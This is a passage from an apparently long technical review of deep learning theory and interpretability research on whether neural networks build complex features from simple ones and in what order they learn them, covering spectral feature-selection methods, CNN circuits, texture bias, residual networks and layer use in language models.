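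The theorem behind this derivation covers only the start of training. If a layer's initial weights have size α, the matrix term changes them by at most about α² in that period, a small fraction of their size. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the early changes but does not prove that the leading eigenvectors come to dominate. It also assumes a smooth non-linear function, which excludes ReLU, and for tanh the matrix term vanishes because σ″(0) is zero. The paper also gives a less formal argument, which does cover ReLU, that higher-order terms mostly cancel when the gradient averages over many examples.

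### A product of four inputs

Consider 100 independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label y = x_1x_2x_3x_4. On the raw inputs, the average of y·x_i·x_j is zero for every pair, so C contains only sampling noise. The calculation therefore needs a non-linear layer first, as in the paper's solvable model. For simplicity, let this layer output only the 4,950 products of two different inputs.

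The entry of C for x_1x_2 and x_3x_4 is now the average of (x_1x_2x_3x_4)(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4), which is 1. The same is true for x_1x_3 with x_2x_4, and for x_1x_4 with x_2x_3. All other entries average zero. Six eigenvectors therefore have nonzero eigenvalues, among them

φ = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and

φ′ = (x_1x_2 − x_3x_4)/√2, with eigenvalue −1.

The next layer can use these two features to recover x_1x_2 and x_3x_4, whose product is the label. The target has degree four in the inputs, but it is now a product of two learned features. It is also a simple function of φ alone, since y = φ² − 1.

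The method keeps all three ways of dividing the four inputs into pairs, because they fit the label equally well. The intermediate features thus depend on the learner as well as on the target. The method would fail if the label were a product of six inputs, because no two pairs would multiply to it and C would again contain only noise.

### When a feature rises above the noise

Among all features φ = v·z with a weight vector v of length 1, the leading eigenvector gives the one for which the average of yφ² is largest in absolute value. Each later eigenvector does the same among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The limit on length favours features that the previous layer already expresses strongly, since a feature that depends on tiny differences between the z's would need large weights to reach a useful size. The method therefore selects features that are simple for the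 previous layer and predictive of the label. The set of simple features changes from layer to layer because the labels have influenced every earlier selection.

With a finite sample, some useless features also seem to predict the label. A real feature should appear when its true correlation ρ, the average of yφ² over the whole data distribution, exceeds this noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the required number of examples is

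n ≈ r²D(r)/ρ².

The effective dimension D(r) is the sum of λ_j/(λ_j + r), where the λ_j are the variances of z along its principal directions, after removing the features already found. It roughly counts the directions whose variance exceeds r. The formula uses the r that maximises r√D(r), with r no larger than the largest λ_j.

The example has 4,950 directions of variance 1. The maximum is at r = 1, where D is 2,475, and φ has ρ = 1. The formula gives about 2,500 examples, although there are 3.9 million possible products of four inputs. If errors in the labels reduced ρ to 0.1, the formula would give about 250,000 examples.

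The theorem bounds the noise from above, so it shows that a certain number of examples is enough to learn the feature, but not that this many are necessary.

Selecting features directly from the labels can take far less data than fitting a predictor first. Recursive Feature Machines fit a kernel predictor and then use its gradients to find important directions. For a quadratic target that depends on a few of d directions, a purely quadratic kernel needs about d² examples before much of the gradients' total magnitude is in the relevant directions. Neural LoFi, which selects features directly from the labels, needs somewhat more than d log d. When d is 1,000, d² is a million and d log d is about 7,000. Neural LoFi needs fewer examples because it discards the weaker eigenvectors, which contain most of the noise.

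### Animals and vehicles

The main test on real data uses the animal-or-vehicle version of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained fully connected and convolutional networks on between 100 and 50,000 images and compared them with Neural LoFi, using architectures of comparable size. Neural LoFi used 4,096 random features per layer and kept 32, 64, 128 and 256 of the selected features in successive layers. With few images, it matched and sometimes beat gradient descent. With more images, it did about as well as networks early in their training, but gradient descent overtook it with more steps. The paper attributes the gap to gradient descent refining its features repeatedly, while Neural LoFi makes a single pass.

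In a fully connected network, keeping an intermediate number of features usually gave the lowest error, and the best number rose or stayed the same as the training set grew. This fits the theory, since a weak eigenvector is mostly noise until there are enough examples to estimate it.

Another experiment tested whether gradient descent finds the same features as Neural LoFi. The researchers trained a four-layer network with 1,000 units per layer on 50,000 images. They measured how much the eight strongest directions in each layer's weights overlapped with the space spanned by Neural LoFi's features for that layer. When they trained the layers in turn, for 200 steps each, the overlap rose in the layer being trained and stayed roughly stable in the layers already trained. The overlap no longer rose in these clear stages when they trained all the layers together. Neural LoFi therefore describes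 layerwise training better than the joint training that practitioners use.

The researchers tested the threshold formula separately by running Neural LoFi on 60,000 images and treating the resulting eigenvectors as the true features. They then repeated the calculation on 100 random subsamples at each smaller size. In a three-layer fully connected network, the overlap with the reference eigenvectors rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* describes the agreement as qualitative, covering the order and approximate scale of the transitions.

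This test shows when Neural LoFi's own eigenvectors become stable, not when a network trained by gradient descent learns the same features. The formula also needed eigenvalues from the full set of images, so it did not forecast what more data would reveal. In the convolutional version, the researchers sorted both the overlaps and the predicted thresholds by size before comparing them, so the comparison cannot show whether the right feature appeared first.

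The convolutional filters are easier to interpret. When applied directly to pixels, Neural LoFi first selected a colour-sensitive filter, then filters for local contrast and edges. In deeper layers, a feature that had responded to edges in general came to respond only to more structured patterns. Neural LoFi never optimises the network end to end, so the presence of such filters in a trained network does not show that joint training was needed to find them.

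### One feature per spatial scale

Neural LoFi selects features for one layer at a time, whereas all the layers learn at once in the multiscale single-index model, which Bruna analyses. The input has K levels of grouping, such as pixels within patches and patches within an image, and each group has d members, so the input has d^K entries. Each level has one feature, a direction θ_k with d entries. The target applies θ_1 to every patch, passes the results through a non-linear function, applies θ_2 to groups of those results, and so on until one number remains. With d = 100 and K = 3, the input has a million entries, but 300 numbers describe all the features.

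The inputs are Gaussian, the non-linear function has a nonzero average slope, and no entry of any θ_k dominates the others. Under these conditions, the average product of the label and each input entry is roughly proportional to the product of the corresponding entries of θ_1, θ_2 and so on. A spectral method can recover the features from these averages with somewhat more than d^⌈K/2⌉ examples, where ⌈K/2⌉ is K/2 rounded up. Online (one-pass) gradient descent needs about d^(K−1) examples. The figures below are for d = 100 and ignore constants and logarithms.

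| Scales | Input entries | Examples, spectral method | Examples, online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10² | 10² |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

These numbers of examples are for recovering all the features, because the layers depend on one another. Let m_k be the overlap between the network's weights at scale k and θ_k, which starts at about 1/√d. The useful part of the gradient for m_1 is proportional to the product of all the other overlaps, since the first layer affects the output only through the layers above. At the start, this part has size about d^(−(K−1)/2). As with the staircase targets, detecting a signal of size c takes about 1/c² examples, so detecting this one takes about d^(K−1) examples.

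The averages also contain unwanted terms of size 1/√d. With three scales and d = 100, these are ten times as large as the initial signal. Bruna shows that the entries of some θ_k appear raised to higher powers in these terms, and that randomly initialised weights barely overlap with the terms. The proof also requires a favourable start, including suitable signs for the overlaps, but the probability of such a start does not shrink as d grows.

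Bruna's procedure maximises correlation with the label because the usual squared error adds a term that depends only on the size of the network's output. Early in training, that term's gradient is about 1/√d and contains no information about the target, so it overwhelms the signal when there are more than two scales.

With two scales, the signal is also about 1/√d, and training with squared error succeeds. In *An MSE Analysis of Online SGD Dynamics* (2026), Dai and Bruna prove that joint training from a random start reaches a substantial overlap at both scales after about d log² d examples. About d log(1/ε) more examples bring both overlaps to within ε of 1. For d = 1,000, the first stage takes about 48,000 examples, ignoring constants, although each input has a million entries.

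In this model, the network learns the fine and coarse features together. While both overlaps are small, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks. If the fine overlap starts at 0.05 and the coarse one at 0.01, both are close to 0.22 a short time later. The target is hierarchical, but the network does not learn the lower level first, so the order claim does not follow from the data claim.

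The result requires the average slope to be nonzero. When it is zero, the growth of each overlap also depends on a power of that overlap, and the signal is initially much weaker. In Dai and Bruna's simulations, online gradient descent failed to learn in this case.

Bruna also shows that depth helps in approximating the target. Under further conditions on the non-linear function, a network with one hidden layer needs more than d^(Cε^(−1/p)) units to bring the squared error below ε, where C and p are positive constants. The exponent grows as ε shrinks, so no fixed power of d is enough for every accuracy.

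### From separate features to a power law

So far each scale has had a single feature. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* considers many features of unequal strength at the same level. The hidden features h_1, h_2 and so on are random polynomials of degree q in d Gaussian inputs. In the simplest case, the label is

y = Σ λ_i(h_i² − 1)/√2,

where the size of λ_i is proportional to i^(−γ). If γ is 1, the tenth feature has a tenth of the first one's strength.

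The learner is a spectral method like that of Tabanelli and colleagues. Feature i contributes an eigenvalue proportional to λ_i, while sampling noise produces eigenvalues of up to about √(d^q/n). The feature therefore becomes detectable at about

n_i = d^q/λ_i²

examples, which grows as i^(2γ). With 100 inputs, ten hidden quadratics and γ = 1, the predictions are as follows, ignoring constants.

| Feature | Examples needed to detect it | Share of label variance still unexplained afterwards |
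|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,500 | 35% |
| 2 | 62,000 | 19% |
| 3 | 140,000 | 12% |
| 5 | 390,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,550,000 | 0% |

As with Tabanelli and colleagues' target, a kernel method needs about 100 million.

With very many features and γ above one half, these separate steps form a power law:

1. With n examples, the learner finds the first m features, where m^(2γ) is proportional to n/d^q. So m is proportional to (n/d^q)^(1/(2γ)).
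2. The remaining error is the sum of λ_i² over all i greater than m. Since λ_i² falls as i^(−2γ), this sum is proportional to m^(1−2γ).
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives an error proportional to (n/d^q)^(−β), with β = 1 − 1/(2γ).

The exponent β is one half for γ = 1 and three quarters for γ = 2, where halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many examples. It stays below 1 however quickly the strengths fall. If γ is below one half, the many weak features together account for most of the variance and the formula no longer applies.

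The paper proves that the method recovers feature i from more than n_i examples, and that with far fewer, the corresponding eigenvector does not align with the feature. Standard bounds are not precise enough to prove this because they require the noise to be smaller than the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. With γ = 1, the gap between the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues is an eleventh of the tenth, so those bounds would require about 121 times as many examples as necessary. In simulations, the features appeared in the predicted order, but the transitions were more gradual than in the theory's infinite-dimensional limit.

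The model explains how abruptly learned features can together produce a smooth power-law learning curve, but it assumes that the strengths of the features also follow a power law.

### What could be measured in a real network

| Model | Measurable prediction | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Neural LoFi | The number of examples at which each feature in each layer appears | Layers learn in turn, from pairs of current features only, with no corrections from above |
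| Multiscale single-index model | Features at different scales emerge together, at a cost of about d^(K−1) examples | One feature per scale, Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of scales |
| Sequential feature recovery | Feature i appears at a sample size proportional to i^(2γ), and the error falls with exponent 1 − 1/(2γ) | A spectral method instead of gradient descent, Gaussian inputs, an assumed power law |

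Neural LoFi is the easiest to apply, because one can compute its thresholds from any labelled dataset. A more direct test than the one on CIFAR-10 would be to train separate networks by gradient descent on samples of different sizes and record when the predicted directions appear in their weights. The two-class task may make the matrix C look more important than it usually is. With c classes, averaging each class's label times z can reveal up to c useful directions in a layer, which may be enough without C.

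The sequential model relates how quickly a network's feature strengths fall to how quickly its error falls with more examples, and the two can be measured separately. If the strengths fell with γ = 1, the error should fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, and a clearly different slope would count against the mechanism. The calculation would need some changes for photographs. The model's noise is about the same in every direction, but photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so weaker features may be subject to less noise. Neural LoFi's effective dimension allows for this and could replace d^q in the thresholds. The error's exponent might then differ from 1 − 1/(2γ).

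Neural LoFi and the multiscale model imply different orders of learning, partly because their initial weights differ. Neural LoFi's derivation gives the upper layers much smaller initial weights and trains the layers in turn, whereas Dai and Bruna initialize both layers at the same scale and train them together. Varying the relative size of the layers' initial weights in a real network would show how much the order depends on it. The d^(K−1) scaling is harder to test, because a photograph contains many features at every scale and the model does not describe how they would compete.

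## Whether trained networks build complex features from simple ones

Cagnetta and colleagues wrote their own grammar, so they could test whether their networks had found its hidden symbols. Nobody has a list of hidden symbols for photographs or text. To check the representation claim on such data, researchers have to work out what a trained network computes, and then whether its complex features depend on its simple ones.

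### What excites the units of an image classifier

The best-known pictures of a feature hierarchy come from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet. Their method takes one strong response in a layer, sets all other responses in that layer to zero, and runs the network backwards to the pixels. At max pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, the method puts the signal back where the largest value came from. The final image shows which structures in the input photograph produced the response.

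Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of each detector they examined. Detectors in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had detectors for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses. LeCun and colleagues described almost exactly this sequence two years later.

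The pictures have limits as evidence. Each reconstruction reuses positions recorded from a particular photograph, so it tends to look like a piece of that photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that in a network without max pooling, the method gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers. The nine strongest responses reveal little about how a detector responds to other images. A picture of what excites a wheel detector does not show that the detector gets its input from edge detectors.

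Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over photographs and recorded what changed. A detector's response dropped when the square covered the structure shown in its visualization, confirming that the structure caused the response. In one photograph of a car, the most active detector in layer 5 responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

They also removed layers and retrained the network from scratch. The original network had a top-5 error of 18.1 per cent, the share of images for which the correct class was not among its five best guesses. The error rose to 22.1 per cent without two middle layers, 22.4 per cent without the two large layers near the top, and 50.1 per cent without all four. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth is important. But the network without all four layers also misclassified 71 per cent of its *training*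 images and had lost most of its parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the error rose because of reduced depth, smaller size or trouble with optimisation.

### Copying layers from one network to another

The first layer of an image network nearly always contains edge detectors and colour blobs, whatever the task, while the last layer must be specific to the classes the network is trained on. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) measured where features change from general to specific. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes.

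Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. With all seven copied, the loss was about 8 percentage points, compared with 25 when one half of the data contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers of a trained network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the *same* classes. The frozen layers had already supported a good solution, but accuracy still fell when the cut came after layers 3 to 6, most of all after layers 4 and 5. Training the copied layers as well removed this drop in accuracy. They concluded that neighbouring middle layers had adapted to one another in a way that training the upper layers alone could not recover.

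These experiments intervene on the network, so they show that the upper layers depend on what the lower ones have learned. When the first three or more layers had random, untrained filters, accuracy was close to chance, although at least one of those networks failed to converge. The experiments do not show which features depend on which others. A "general" feature also need not be simple, since a face detector would be complex and still useful for many tasks.

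### A car from wheels and windows

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the connections between units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One unit in the middle-to-late layers responds to cars. Its incoming weights are positive for window detectors at the top of its field of view and for wheel detectors at the bottom. The textbook example, including the position of the parts, therefore exists in at least one real network.

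Another circuit detects dogs' heads over four layers. Through most of these layers, the network keeps separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other. It then combines them into units that respond to both. A unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues note that gradient descent could instead have produced a detector that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

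The strongest case concerns a simpler feature. Curve detectors respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues tested them in several independent ways:

- They generated images that maximise a unit's response, and these contained curves.
- They drew artificial curves, straight lines and corners, and the units responded only to curves near the expected orientation.
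- They rotated photographs, and as one unit's response faded, the unit for the next orientation took over.
- They read the weights. A curve detector receives positive input from earlier, cruder curve detectors at each point along the curve, and negative input from those with the opposite orientation.
- They set all the weights by hand according to this scheme, and the result closely imitated the original units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out this reconstruction in full.

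Reading the weights gives better evidence than correlating responses. If the weight from a wheel detector to the car unit is positive, then by arithmetic, activity in the detector raises the car unit's input. But the label "wheel detector" still rests on what excites the unit, and each unit's many small weights could have a large combined effect. Olah and colleagues rightly propose editing the weights to check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Zoom In* reports the connections in the car and dog circuits, but does not report that check for them.

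The next layer of InceptionV1 has no dedicated car unit. Instead, the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs, presumably because this lets the network store more features than it has units. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Examining units one at a time can therefore miss complex features. It is also unclear how typical the circuits are. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different architectures but call their evidence for universality anecdotal.

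### Good accuracy from small patches

A network that contains a car circuit may still classify most cars in some other way. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that cannot combine parts into large objects. It computes evidence for each class from each small patch of the image separately, then averages the results. The positions of the patches don't affect the average, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

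BagNet, using patches of 17 × 17 pixels from images of 224 × 224, included the correct class in its five best guesses 80.5 per cent of the time, as often as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it did so 87.6 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, which has the same design but no limit on patch size, reaches about 93 per cent. Many of the useful clues were not parts of the object. For example, the network often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

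The result limits the data claim for this benchmark more than the representation claim. A BagNet is a deep network, and it may well build complicated features from simple ones within each patch. But it can classify most ImageNet images correctly without the final step from parts to a whole.

Among ordinary networks, VGG-16, which has 16 layers, also seemed to skip that step. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images while preserving their local statistics, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, though people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. Masking two patches more than 30 pixels apart had nearly the same effect on VGG-16 as the sum of the effects of masking each alone, so the network combined distant parts mostly by addition. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

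### Texture, local shape and the arrangement of parts

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the usual account by making 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showing them to people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 and 42.9 per cent for AlexNet.

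They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70 per cent top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10 per cent on the repainted version. The same architecture can thus rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on the training data.

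In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation. The texture in the conflict images covered the background as well as the object and often included pieces of contour. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept.

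| What the experimenters did to the image | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed away the texture | 80% | – | – |
| Shuffled a 3 × 3 grid of pieces | 83% | – | – |
| Shuffled a 6 × 6 grid of pieces | 28% | 62% | 76% |

The pieces in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches that are enough for a BagNet. So although small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 does not classify it from small patches alone. It needs intact structure at a scale between 37 and 75 pixels, which suggests that it uses contours and parts. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, and these may account for some of the lost accuracy. Modern training recovers much of that accuracy with the same architecture, so the weakness comes largely from how people trained the older networks.

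Neither experiment measures whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, as a car circuit that detects windows above wheels would. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both images, which would happen about 1 per cent of the time if it guessed among the nine categories.

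Scores on the anagrams ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level across 86 models. A BagNet scored near chance. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through an operation called attention. Two that each classify about 75 per cent of ImageNet correctly had very different anagram scores. The one trained on class labels scored 24 per cent, while SigLIP, trained to match images with text, scored 78 per cent. Training on repainted images barely improved anagram scores, although it had greatly increased the preference for shape.

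Doshi and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61 per cent. They stopped each patch from attending to patches more than one or two away, in one part of the network at a time. The score fell sharply, most of all when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking the nearby patches instead changed little. So in this model, the middle layers combine distant parts of the image, and recognition depends on that combination. The same treatment had less effect on the transformer trained on class labels.

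Models that answer questions about images still choose the shape less often than people do on the conflict test. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that they chose it between 53 and 74 per cent of the time.

### Residual networks as collections of short paths

Another challenge comes from very deep networks. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so two blocks compute

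y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)).

In a residual network with two blocks, a signal can pass through or skip each block, which gives four paths. With n blocks, there are 2^n paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie argue in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) that such a network resembles an ensemble of shallow networks more than a single deep sequence of layers.

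They deleted layers or blocks from trained networks without retraining them. In VGG, which has no shortcuts, deleting any layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference. Swapping blocks out of order raised the error only gradually. The residual network results are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each layer needs the exact features of the one below.

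They also measured how much gradient reached the input along paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, to match those lengths, had an error of 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training.

The committee analogy goes too far in one respect, because f_2 is non-linear and so f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) does not split into one part that depends only on y_0 and another that depends only on f_1(y_0). The second block can compute something that requires both, as a car detector requires wheels and windows. Deleting ten blocks also raised the error from about 6 to about 20 per cent, so removing many blocks together does considerable harm. Five to 17 blocks contain 10 to 34 layers, which is more than enough for a hierarchy that runs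 from edges through motifs and parts to objects.

Two papers refined this account within months. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, showed that the effective paths lengthen as training proceeds. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced depth with parallel blocks while keeping the number of parameters at 1.7 million. The error on CIFAR-10 was 7.37 per cent with 8 layers and 6.42 per cent with 14, compared with 6.37 per cent for the better of two 110-layer networks. On this task, depth helps up to about a dozen layers but adds almost nothing over the next hundred.

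### What the later layers of a language model do

Most language models are transformers, which are also residual networks. At each position in a text, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes earlier experiments with results like those of Veit and colleagues. Lad and colleagues could skip layers or swap neighbouring ones with little harm, except at the two ends of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model got worse at mathematics.

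One would therefore expect composition in mathematics, and Csordás and colleagues concentrated on it. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. These contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second half, although skipping a second-half layer still worsened the prediction for the current token. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the second-half layers were not storing intermediate results for later use.

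The logit lens shows what they do instead by applying the model's output layer to the residual stream partway through the network. From about the middle of the network onwards, the intermediate predictions move steadily towards the final one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in several open-weight models. The top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, roughly a statistical guess, and deeper layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

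Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, as they should if a model solves problems in steps. Questions that chain together more facts did not depend on later layers, and neither did harder competition problems in mathematics. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and found that models trained to reason at length in writing do not use more layers. It also found that larger models use roughly the same fraction of their layers as smaller ones, so the number of useful layers still grows as models get deeper.

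Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This counts against the idea that extra layers add new stages at the end. The models could still be building complex features from simple ones, because two models that built the same features in the same order would also match in this way.

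Circuit tracing provides evidence to the contrary. It breaks a model's activity into interpretable features and follows their effects on one another from layer to layer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas on the path from the mention of Dallas to the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

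The two sets of findings are compatible. Swapping features shows that a particular two-step computation occurs, and it could take place entirely in the first half of a model, where Csordás and colleagues also saw layers building on one another. They found that models use the same amount of depth as problems get harder. This does not establish their further claim that no composition happens in the arithmetic examples, because a fixed circuit can contain several steps. Their samples were also small, with ten problems for most of the layer-skipping results and twenty for each level of difficulty.

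The fixed depth may also result from training on ordinary text. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was stronger in a variant that reuses the same layers, and stronger still when the model had to predict only the answers, not the questions.

### Why steady improvement does not settle the matter

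In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (2023), He and Su measured the spread of examples within each class relative to the distance between classes. In trained image classifiers, this ratio shrinks by a roughly constant factor with every layer. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern in language models. From the first layer to the last, each layer improves the prediction of the next token by about the same factor, in transformers and in two other architectures. If each layer removed 5 per cent of the remaining error, about 13 per cent of the original error would be left after 40 layers.

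It is tempting to read this as a hierarchy under construction, and Zeiler and Fergus read a similar result that way. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of their network to recognise the 256 categories of another image collection. Accuracy rose from 24.6 per cent with the first layer to 51.3 with the fourth and 71.7 with the seventh. But two very different networks could produce the same curve:

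- Suppose the target has many levels, each built from the one below, and they account for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its variance. A network that computes one level per layer halves the squared error at every layer.
- Suppose instead that every layer moves a rough first guess 29 per cent of the remaining way towards the answer. The squared error again halves at every layer, although no layer computes a new kind of feature.

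The regularity constrains theories of depth, since a model in which the error stayed flat for twenty layers and then fell suddenly would contradict it. But it is not enough to distinguish composition from refinement. It also fits the findings on Llama, because layers that only sharpen the current prediction can still reduce its error by the usual factor. Telling the two apart requires disabling a simple feature and checking whether the complex one disappears.

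### How much of the claim holds, and where

The claim is well established for the lower and middle layers of convolutional image classifiers. In InceptionV1, the weights show how curve detectors arise from simpler detectors, and curve detectors built by hand work in much the same way. The evidence that such networks assemble whole objects from parts is more limited. It comes from a few circuits in one network, and standard training on ImageNet does little to make a network rely on such circuits. Some newer vision transformers do depend on how distant parts of an object are arranged, as interventions on DINOv2 show, but nobody has traced how these models build a feature for a whole animal from features for its parts.

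Very deep residual networks and language models seem to use only some of their layers to combine simple features into complex ones. Many of the other layers adjust an answer that is already taking shape. This makes it less plausible that each layer adds one level of abstraction, as the proofs about random grammars and nested labels might suggest. A theory that assigns each level of a target to its own layer or fixed block of layers does not describe the second half of Llama's layers.

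None of these experiments compares the number of examples needed with and without the intermediate features, so they leave the cost claim untested.

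## Whether simple features are learned before complex ones

Experiments on finished networks cannot show the order in which their features formed. If a network builds wheel detectors from edge detectors, useful edge detectors should come first. Researchers have measured three kinds of order during training, and discussions often merge them:

- Simple functions before complex ones. Early in training, a weighted sum of the pixels could reproduce most of the network's correct answers, and later it could not.
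- Broad categories before fine ones. The network separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon.
- Lower layers before higher ones. The layers nearest the input reach their final state first.

A network can learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, simple functions before complex ones, or lower layers before upper ones, and any of these can occur without the others. Telling animals from vehicles may take a complicated function of the pixels, while colour alone may separate a canary from a robin. A network with only one hidden layer can still learn a staircase target in stages. When Yosinski and colleagues copied trained lower layers into a new network and froze them, those layers were finished before the new training began, regardless of the order in which the upper layers learned their features.

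In the lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis argues that networks tend to learn the lower layers earlier because simple, predictive features tend to sit there. This is plausible but needs its own evidence, because even the simplest function has to pass through every layer to reach the output, so the upper layers must start learning before the lower ones have finished.

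### A small tree of categories

The clearest theory of broad-to-fine learning concerns deep linear networks, which have no non-linear function between their layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns from small initial weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to categories, using a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as examples.

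A slightly extended version of that example has seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network receives an item's name and must output 1 for each property the item has and 0 for the rest.

The singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into four patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. The singular value s measures the strength of each pattern. The animal–plant pattern draws on six properties, because moving, flying and swimming indicate an animal, while roots, bark and petals indicate a plant. Its singular value is √3. The canary–salmon pattern draws only on flying and swimming, and its singular value is 1.

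In a network with one hidden layer, each pattern has a strength a in the first weight matrix and b in the second. The network has learned the pattern when the product u = ab equals s. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a pattern that is still weak grows slowly. If a and b start equal, the product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where one unit of time is 1/η passes through the items for a step size η. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and so the stronger patterns pull ahead. Growing from a small value ε to within ε of s takes a time of about (1/s) ln(s/ε). A network with a single weight matrix takes about ln(s/ε) instead. For ε = 0.001 the times are as follows.

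| Pattern | Singular value | One hidden layer | No hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

At time 3, the network with a hidden layer has learned 95 per cent of the animal–plant pattern but 29 per cent of the canary–salmon pattern. At any given moment, the network without a hidden layer has learned practically the same fraction of every pattern.

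The staged learning also produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned what animals have in common but not how they differ, it partly attributes the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. In this example, its output for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never shows this rise and fall, and they compare the temporary mistakes to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

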